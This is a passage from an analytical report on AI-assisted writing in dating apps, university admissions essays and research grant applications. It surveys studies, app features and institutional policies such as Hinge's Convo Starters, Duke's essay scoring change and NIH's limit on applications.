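When someone uses an outside chatbot to write a reply, the dating app receives only the finished message. Tinder already uses language models to flag potentially harmful messages, but while a threat can be recognized from its text, the text of a joke doesn't show who wrote it. An app might notice that a user took a screenshot or pasted something in, but people also send screenshots to their friends, and a retyped reply would look like any other typing.

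According to The Next Web, software that looks for AI phrasing is unreliable, and no dating app has deployed it. A ten-word opening line would give it very little text to analyze. A developer in New Zealand has released an iPhone app called Chatfish that lets recipients check screenshots themselves, but its accuracy is hard to verify.

Both kinds of tool reduce the other person's privacy. When Dan uploads a screenshot, he also gives another company whatever his match has told him about herself, and she has no way of knowing. The same happens to his messages if she uses a tool to check them for AI.

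### Rules on photos but not on text

The Next Web reports that Match, Hinge and Bumble have policies against photos manipulated with AI, but none against AI-written messages. One likely reason is that photos are easier to check. An app can compare a photo with the user's face, and so can the other person on the first date, but neither has a similar record of how the user writes.

The heads of Match Group and Hinge have shown little interest in a rule on AI-written text. Spencer Rascoff, who runs Match Group, told Bloomberg that the company hadn't focused enough on the issue yet. He said "there's not much we can do about" people who get coaching outside the app. Jackie Jantos, who runs Hinge, said the company doesn't want to be "overly prescriptive", though "it's really important for humans to be humans".

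Rascoff is right that a ban would be nearly impossible to enforce, and it would put honest users at a disadvantage, as Anthropic's ban did to honest applicants. But an app can reduce the pressure to use AI without knowing who wrote a message, by controlling how many people each user writes to, what its own tools do and how soon two people talk or meet.

Another proposal, made in The Conversation, is that apps do more to tell users when someone is using AI in their interactions. An app could reliably label only text written with its own tools. Disclosure badly hurt the writer in Zhu and Molnar's experiment, so many users would probably switch to ChatGPT to avoid the label. Recipients might then trust unlabeled messages more than they should.

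### Help for shy users

Global Dating Insights' *Hinge CEO* reports Jantos's argument that many people in their twenties use AI to start conversations because they lack confidence. She says they spend about 1,000 fewer hours a year with others than people that age did two decades ago. Kwok and Vanderbilt add that nearly 40% of Hinge users find it very difficult to answer the profile questions. Coaching could help such people say what they would say if they were less nervous or tired. This argument applies well to someone like Marie Lansley, whose opening messages undersell her, and it is stronger if the tool leaves her to choose the words.

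The same facts could support the opposite conclusion. If young people are nervous because they get too little practice, a chatbot that handles the awkward moments gives them even less. McKeever and Brunning (2025) make this argument in *Experts warn of an ‘intimate authenticity crisis’* and add that an AI "wingman" is of little use on the date itself. Jantos shares some of the concern. In an interview described in Global Dating Insights' *Hinge CEO Warns AI Is Replacing the Friction In Dating*, she said "the burden is the gift" about young people who take their troubles to ChatGPT to avoid burdening friends.

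The disagreement is about whether coaching teaches people to write better or only helps them with the message they are writing. Hinge could test this by giving tips to a random group of new users for three months and then taking the tips away. Their later messages should get more replies than those of users who never had tips if the coaching taught them something, and fewer if they had come to depend on it.

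### The academics' open letter

Natasha McKeever and Luke Brunning, who study the ethics of relationships at the University of Leeds, were among the first to sign an open letter about AI in online dating. The letter came out of a workshop at the university on human-AI relationships. Nine people had agreed to sign when Perez Vallejos circulated the draft in January 2025 (*Open Letter*). She wrote that the letter would highlight the risks and acceptable uses of AI in a setting where people seek intimacy and may be vulnerable.

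Brunning complained in the BBC's *AI in dating apps 'a threat to authentic intimacy'* that dating app companies keep innovating with "no real ethical oversight". He also asked whether AI would cause problems for people who don't normally use it but find themselves on apps where it is common. His question is close to a worry that people will feel compelled to use AI, but he had no measurements to answer it.

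McKeever and Brunning expect the harm to fall mainly on women, who already deal with more timewasters and harassment. Women would have to work harder to identify sincere men, while conversation tools would let some men pursue many women at once. McKeever and Brunning also think AI trained on existing conversations will reproduce the competitive banter that people find stressful. They want companies to be open about how their apps work and to make dating calmer, for instance by changing how they charge and finding alternatives to swiping.

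Lawmakers have concentrated on fraud. A new American law requires apps to notify users when someone they have been talking to is banned for fraud (Shiel, 2026, *New US law requires dating apps to include warnings on romance scams*). The law wouldn't have helped Rachel, whose match was a real man who wanted a date. The industry may set its own rules on AI writing. Its British trade body, the Online Dating and Discovery Association, asked Brunning and McKeever to review its standards, partly because of the growing use of AI. Brunning told the University of Leeds that he expected to publish the revised standards in October.

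Regulators could control the apps' own tools fairly easily, for example by requiring companies to turn them off by default. The rules would also have to cover companies like Rizz, or daters would get the same help elsewhere. General chatbots would be harder to cover, because users can ask for a witty reply without saying it is for a date.

### What apps gain from more messages

Hinge found that likes sent with a comment were twice as likely to lead to a date, and says it created Convo Starters because of this. In early tests, people sent more comments. But people who already commented may have been keener or more selective than the others, so getting everyone to comment wouldn't necessarily produce more dates.

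Suppose a woman receives 100 likes a week, 20 of them with comments, and has time for six conversations. She chooses two of the 20 commenters and four of the other 80 men, so a comment doubles a man's chance from 5% to 10%. If an AI tool then raises the number of comments to 60 and she still favors commenters two to one, each commenter has a 7.5% chance and everyone else has 3.75%.

The company can report that comments have tripled and that they still double a man's chances, but she still has six conversations. Men who always commented are worse off, and so are men who still don't comment. This example ignores any improvement in the conversations themselves, which might be the main benefit of a good first message.

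Built-in help can also make AI the default. Hinge's Convo Starters appears when a user taps to send a like, unless they have turned it off, so people who would never open ChatGPT to write a message may still see AI suggestions. Hinge tailors the suggestions to the photo or answer being liked. If they vary little between senders, a woman with one striking holiday photo may get the same question about it from a dozen men.

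The BBC reports that Match Group told shareholders that AI could improve conversations and help people keep up with several matches at once. More conversations might keep users on the app, but a personal message would then be weaker evidence of interest. Match Group also said that it didn't use bots to chat with users.

But apps lose money if users give up. Worldwide revenue from dating apps fell for the first time in 2025, according to Marketplace's *Dating apps are refocusing in hopes of regaining users* (2026). An article from Warwick Business School attributes some of the boredom with apps to a growing belief that their algorithms favor short-term engagement over meaningful connections. Jantos made a similar criticism of businesses that depend on attention in a talk reported by Hinge (2026).

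Hinge's founder, Justin McLeod, told Masters of Scale that the company decides whether to release a feature based on whether it gets people out on good dates. Hinge's announcement of Convo Starters gives figures for confidence and comments, but none for dates resulting from the tool. The policy doesn't seem to have hurt the business. Lake reports that in early 2025 Hinge's revenue was 23% higher than a year before, while Tinder's had fallen 3% and Bumble's nearly 8%. Hinge differs from the other two in many ways, so its policy on features may not explain the growth.

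Apps can also make money by selling AI help to a minority of users. Grindr, an app for gay men, charges $120 a month for Edge, which assesses compatibility and recommends dates, while most add-ons on dating apps cost between $15 and $50. Fewer than 10% of Grindr's users pay for a subscription, but they bring in more than 80% of its revenue. If Edge finds people who suit each other, a match who doesn't subscribe also benefits. But much of the value of a paid tool that wrote better opening messages would come from other users not having it.

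### Limits, voices and identity checks

The virtual roses in the South Korean experiment show how an app could let people signal interest without relying on text. A limit on likes would work similarly, even if a chatbot wrote all of Dan's messages. If the app sold extra likes, his likes would be a weaker sign of interest because they would partly reflect his budget.

Bumble used to require women to send the first message, so men couldn't start a conversation, with or without AI. Since August 2026 men have been able to write first, according to ABC News' *What to know about Bumble's 'women-first' messaging changes* (2026). Bumble cites its own data that people feel more confident when they can choose how a conversation begins. The change also lets men who use AI for opening lines send them to more people.

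McLeod has left Hinge to start Overtone, a matchmaking service that will rely on voice and make curated introductions. He says users will not swipe or juggle many chats, according to SEXTECHGUIDE's *Dating Appdates (Aug '26)* (2026). Match Group is among the investors. In August 2026, Overtone had only a waiting list.

Using a chatbot is harder in a live conversation than in a text chat, but still possible. The Next Web mentions a woman in San Diego who described a phone call with a man who seemed to be reading a script that a chatbot had written from her profile. Reading from a script would be more obvious on video, but video might also put off the shy people the apps say they want to help. A recorded voice note offers less protection than a live conversation because the sender can read out anything and record it again if it sounds wrong.

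In July 2026, Hinge also introduced Friend's Take, which lets friends and family add text, photos, voice notes or videos to a user's profile. These contributions resemble job references, and a friend's voice is harder to fake than a line of text. But the user reviews every contribution and chooses up to three to display, so a match will see only the flattering ones. Friends may also use a chatbot to write their contributions.

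Identity checks can help show that a user is a real person who looks like their photos, but not who writes their messages. Rachel's match could have passed every check. The checks are also becoming harder because AI can generate faces, voices and video, according to a white paper described in Global Dating Insights' *Sumsub and ODDA Release Report on AI Romance Fraud*. Sumsub sells identity checks, so it benefits from that concern.

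### Meeting sooner

AI has less opportunity to misrepresent people who write less to each other before they meet. Fortune (2026) reports that Tinder has added a tab for local events, such as trivia nights and ceramics classes, and that Bumble is testing a separate app, Plans, where people meet at an event and can match afterward. Tinder also has a speed-dating feature, according to Axios' *Tinder wants to fix dating apps with AI* (2026). Hinge's Date Ideas lets people show on their profiles what they would like to do on a first date, which makes it easier for a match to suggest a date.

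Some people use the chat to decide whether a stranger is safe to meet, so shortening it gives them less to judge by. Maia Haworth, a 27-year-old in Chicago, told Marketplace about a Hinge date who turned out to be unemployed and shorter than he had claimed. He then said he had taken ketamine earlier, and she began to feel unsafe. She would have been better off learning this at a trivia night with other people around.

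AI matchmakers such as Bee keep the chat but remove the contest to write the best opening line. A woman who receives one introduction no longer has to choose among fifty messages, so Dan has less reason to worry about how his compares. He could still polish what he tells the matchmaker, but he would gain less from that if he wanted a compatible partner, because a false description would bring him people who suit somebody else. A good interview doesn't guarantee a good match, though. Lansley told ABC News that another AI matchmaker, Known, asked deeper questions than ordinary apps do, but her first match wasn't a perfect fit.

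Few of these features have published results on dates or relationships.

| Feature | Published result | Type of evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge Convo Starters | 35% felt more confident reaching out | Company claim about confidence | Hinge |
| Hinge Date Ideas | 54% felt more confident asking someone out | Company claim about confidence | Hinge |
| Choosing who writes first on Bumble | Nearly two-thirds felt more confident | Company claim about confidence | Bumble |
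| Tinder's events tab | 71% of eligible users aged 18 to 24 engaged with it in Los Angeles | Company claim about use | Fortune |
| Tinder Learning Mode | Women were more likely to return in their first week | Company test of use | IBTimes UK |
| Tokyo government's dating app | 285 couples married | Outcome count without a comparison | SEXTECHGUIDE |
| Virtual roses, 2008 | A rose raised acceptance by about 20% | Independent experiment on accepted proposals | Lee and Niederle |

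Marriage is the outcome many daters want, but some of the couples who married in Tokyo might have met another way, and people who join a government dating service may be unusually keen to marry. Tinder's test involved 14 million users, but its result is hard to interpret. A woman might return to the app because she liked the people she saw, or because she hadn't yet found anyone she wanted to meet.

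## College essays and research grant applications

Selective universities and research funders also get more applicants than they can admit or fund, and they choose partly by reading what applicants write. An admissions essay is supposed to show how well someone writes, why they want to study and whether they suit the course. Duke University's admissions dean said in Duke Today's *Duke Makes SAT Essay, ACT Writing Test Optional for Applicants* (2018) that writing was "particularly meaningful" for getting a sense of a student.

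Essays did contain some information about ability. Berger and Toubia, in *The topography of thought*, analyzed more than 40,000 application essays and found that students who covered a wide range of ideas in small steps between related ones later did better academically. Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*, studied 8,685 essays that students at three American institutions had written before ChatGPT. They had a recent OpenAI model answer the same prompts, then measured how much each student's ideas differed from those that recurred in the AI essays. Students whose ideas differed more tended to have higher SAT scores and college grades.

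The link was weak, though. By a rough calculation from the study's figures, it accounts for about 1% of the variation in SAT scores and about 0.25% of the variation in grades. The sample included only students who had enrolled, which may hide a stronger link among all applicants. Still, losing this information would do little to reduce an admissions office's ability to predict grades.

### How many applicants use AI

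Three studies used software to estimate AI use from the essays themselves. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examined 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy. *Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays* (Hagemann, 2026) sampled essays sent to one medical school. *The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (Lee, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 81,663 applications to a selective university.

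| Applicants | Admissions cycle | What the software estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy master's | 2025 | Applicants who sent at least one essay written mainly by AI | 56% |
| Medical school | 2023–24 | Personal essays that AI had probably helped write | 12.3% |
| Selective university | 2023–24 | Average share of AI text in an essay | About 8% for better-off applicants, 10% for poorer ones |

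The last two figures are probably somewhat too high, because the same methods gave 2.7% and 3% to 5% for essays written before AI use was common. The policy program's figure is more likely to be too low, because the software flagged almost no essays written before ChatGPT, and Isley and colleagues counted only essays that it flagged with high confidence. Each applicant to that program sent five essays, and one AI-written essay put them in the 56%.

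The policy program and the medical schools' shared application service both prohibited AI-written essays and required applicants to certify that they had complied. In the policy program, the share of applicants who submitted an AI-written essay still rose by about 20 percentage points a year, reaching 69% among international applicants and 39% among Americans.

### More polished and more alike

In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared personal statements from 372,793 applicants, some written before ChatGPT's release and some after. The later essays used more varied words but expressed more similar ideas. Raters still judged the later essays more creative because of their wording. Controlled experiments in the same study confirmed that using AI has this effect. An admissions officer may therefore find each essay fresh while learning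 less about how its writer differs from other applicants.

Lee and colleagues also found that writing style became a weaker predictor of admission. In 2020, successful applicants used slightly more varied vocabulary and more complex sentences than rejected ones, but by 2024 these differences had largely disappeared. They had begun to shrink before ChatGPT, so AI can explain only part of the change. None of these studies tests whether essays have become worse at predicting college grades. A university could test this by comparing the essays and grades of students who enrolled before and after 2022.

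### Better essays but fewer offers

In the policy program, essays improved sharply after ChatGPT's release, mostly in grammar, style and clarity. Yet in 2023 and 2024, each AI-written essay an applicant sent was associated with a 7.7-percentage-point drop in the chance of admission. Most of that gap reflected other differences between applicants. After Isley and colleagues adjusted for about 400 characteristics, including grades and the strength of recommendation letters, the drop was 1.5 points per essay, or about 3.5 points for the typical AI user. Among applicants whose essays were of similar quality, it was about 6 points.

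The program didn't use detection software, so its staff must have recognized AI writing or disliked something that tends to come with it. Isley and colleagues had five admissions officers rate up to 100 essays each, half of them probably written by AI. An AI-written essay had about a 70% chance of arousing more suspicion than a human-written one. The recruiters judging cover letters did no better than chance. The officers may have done better because the essays were personal and because they read so many of them.

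The officers still made many mistakes. About a third of the essays they suspected of being AI-written were not, according to the software. They rated suspected essays lower even when the measured quality was similar, while actual AI authorship made no clear difference to the ratings. An applicant who writes smoothly without help may therefore be marked down as much as one who used a chatbot.

These results suggest that applicants to this program did not need AI to keep up. Those who broke the rule seem to have done worse, contrary to the familiar objection, made by an academic named Ali in The Nation (2024), that an unenforceable ban hurts honest people. Hagemann found no link between signs of AI use and either interview invitations or acceptance at the medical school. Applicants may not know this, since universities rarely explain a rejection. Someone who believes that everyone else's essays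 are getting better may feel pressure to use AI even if it lowers their chances, and others may use it just to avoid writing five essays.

The penalty may fall hardest on poorer applicants. Lee and colleagues compared applicants whose essays contained about 13% AI text with applicants who had similar grades and test scores but no detectable AI use. The first group's odds of success were 22% lower for those who had qualified for a fee waiver and 11% lower for the rest. Poorer students may have less practice at getting good text out of a chatbot, or readers may be more suspicious of polished writing from a poorer applicant. The data don't show which explanation is right, or rule out unmeasured differences between the essays.

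### What universities have changed

Duke stopped scoring application essays in the 2023–24 cycle. It had given each essay a score from one to five, as part of a 30-point scale, according to Inside Higher Ed. Christoph Guttentag, the admissions dean, told The Duke Chronicle (2024) that the reasons were AI and the growing use of admissions consultants. Admissions officers still read and consider the essays. Removing the score probably reduces what applicants can gain from polishing their essays, but they can no longer tell how much the essay counts, so anxious applicants may polish just as much.

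In 2018, Duke made the writing sections of the SAT and ACT optional, partly to remove a barrier for students from low-income families. Students wrote those essays under supervision, which made them harder to fake than application essays. Requiring a supervised essay now would give Duke a sample of each applicant's own writing, but it would also bring back the barrier.

UCAS, which handles applications to British universities, used to ask applicants for an open-ended essay about themselves of up to 4,000 characters. For courses starting in 2026, applicants answer three questions instead, beginning with why they want to study the subject, as ITV News' *Students applying to UK universities will not need to write personal statement* (2024) reported.

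UCAS gives reasons other than AI for this change. According to its *Reforming admissions*, the questions will give students focus and help universities compare applicants. In its guidance, UCAS also stresses fairness to those with less support. In its research, 79% of students had found the old statement difficult to write without help, according to FE Week's *Personal statements reforms to ‘level playing field’*. Lee Elliot Major, a professor at the University of Exeter, came closest to raising a concern about AI when he welcomed the structure as a way to "deter fabrication".

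The new format probably helps students who had nobody to tell them what to include. In a UCAS survey (2025), 65% of the English teachers who knew about the change said it had improved the process. But a chatbot can answer three questions as easily as one, and the answer to "Why do you want to study this course?" is as hard to check as the answer to "Why Anthropic?"

The policy program overhauled its admissions process for the 2025 cycle after seeing Isley and colleagues' results, so the researchers left that year's decisions out of their analysis.

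### A limit on grant applications

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, said in a policy notice that AI tools had enabled some researchers to submit more than 40 applications in a single round, which strained its reviewers (NIH, 2025). Since September 2025, it has accepted no more than six applications per lead researcher each calendar year. It also does not consider a proposal to be the applicant's original idea if AI "substantially developed" all or any section of it.

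Like a job site, NIH can enforce a limit on the number of applications more easily than a rule on AI. It says it uses detection software, but its notice allows AI help with "limited aspects" of an application without defining them. But if NIH detects AI after making an award, it can suspend or end the grant and refer the case for a misconduct investigation.

NIH's limit of six applications a year affects few researchers directly because, as the agency acknowledges, few ever submitted more. The others no longer have to compete with someone who submits forty proposals, but little else changes for them. The limit does nothing to discourage polishing, and it gives researchers who reach it more reason to make each proposal as good as possible.

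### AI use and funding success

*The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines confidential proposals from two large American universities, including those that were not funded. About 4,100 had gone to NIH and 1,600 to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other sciences. The researchers estimated AI use from the abstracts and compared each scientist's proposals with one another, so differences in talent or reputation couldn't explain the results.

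At NIH, proposals with high AI use were about 4 percentage points more likely to win funding than those with low use. At NSF there was no clear difference, though the smaller sample could have hidden a modest one. The NIH result doesn't prove that AI helped, because scientists may have used it more for safe projects that would have done well anyway.

If AI did help proposals win funding, scientists would face the same pressure to use it as job applicants whose letters go through software that favors AI-written text. Suppose an agency funds 20 of every 100 proposals and using AI adds 4 percentage points to an applicant's chance of success. If all but one applicant used it, the users would each have about a 20% chance, the same as if nobody used it, and the one who didn't would have a 16% chance.

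Qian and colleagues also found that proposals with more AI use were closer in content to what the same agency had funded the year before. When they had AI rewrite abstracts from 2021, their measure of similarity hardly changed, so it seems to capture ideas rather than wording. Among funded projects, high AI use was associated with ranking four or five places lower out of 100 for distinctiveness. A funder that wants unusual research therefore has a reason to care about AI use even if it can judge every proposal accurately.

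The study covers only two universities, and other data can't easily make up for that. *LLM Signals in Funded Grants* (Naser, 2026) looks for AI wording in 221,425 abstracts from NIH, NSF and Britain's main research funder. But all of those proposals were successful, so they can't show whether AI improved anyone's chances.

### Complex writing and weak papers

Scientific papers provide evidence on what expert readers can learn from polished writing. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues studied 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online, usually before a journal accepts them) from 2018 to June 2024. They measured the complexity of the writing by the length of sentences and words, and treated later publication in a journal or conference as a sign of quality.

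Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. An editor who doesn't know which papers were AI-assisted may therefore learn very little from complex prose, whereas one who knew could count it in favor of the papers written without AI and against the others.

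Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI writing often hides weak research. That is plausible, but reviewers read the prose as well as the results, and some may have marked papers down for sounding like AI. The software also estimated AI use from abstracts alone, so it would have missed authors who edited the text heavily.

Researchers who adopted AI later posted between 36% and 60% more papers than similar researchers who didn't, depending on the site. The increase was largest, at up to 89%, for those with Asian names at Asian institutions, who probably saved the most effort by not having to write in a second language. Productive people may be quicker to adopt AI, so AI may not have caused the whole increase. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that overloaded editors will rely more on an author's reputation and institution, as employers on Freelancer.com came to rely more on work histories.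 That would hurt many of the researchers whom AI had helped.

### How the contests differ

| Contest | Places | How the reader can check | Is writing part of what follows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small coding job | One | A trial, if the job is worth it | Hardly |
| Dating | One partner, or a few dates | Meeting in person | Partly, as the couple keep talking |
| Selective university | Hundreds or more | Grades, tests and references, with interviews for some | Yes, on most courses |
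| Research grant | As many as the budget allows | Expert review of the plan and past work | Yes, in later papers and proposals |

When only one bidder can win, each has reason to worry if even one rival has a much better proposal. A university applicant competes for one of many places, so one rival's use of a chatbot hardly affects the applicant's chances. The standard rises only if many applicants improve. The pressure to use AI in admissions therefore depends more on how many other applicants people believe are using it.

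Interviewing every applicant would be expensive for universities. The one Lee and colleagues studied received about 17,700 applications in the 2023–24 cycle, so a 20-minute interview for each would take nearly 5,900 hours. The medical school interviewed about a quarter of its applicants, but only after reading their applications. Universities can still judge applicants by years of grades, which a newcomer on Freelancer.com can't offer. The essay matters most for students whose grades understate their ability, so they have the most to lose if readers stop trusting it.

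Grant reviewers can judge AI-written applications better than most readers can judge AI-written text, because much of what they assess is in the application itself. A sound plan for an experiment is still sound if AI drafted it. But a plan doesn't show that the applicants can carry it out. In Qian and colleagues' data, NIH projects with high AI use led to about 5% more papers in their first year or two, with no clear increase in highly cited ones.

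When the later work involves writing, an AI-written application doesn't show whether the applicant can do it. Policy students, for example, will have to write memos. But Isley and colleagues point out that AI-assisted writing is becoming normal professional practice. If graduates will write their memos with AI, a policy program could let applicants use it too and judge what they do with it. A program that wants people who can think through a problem on paper without help will have to watch applicants write.
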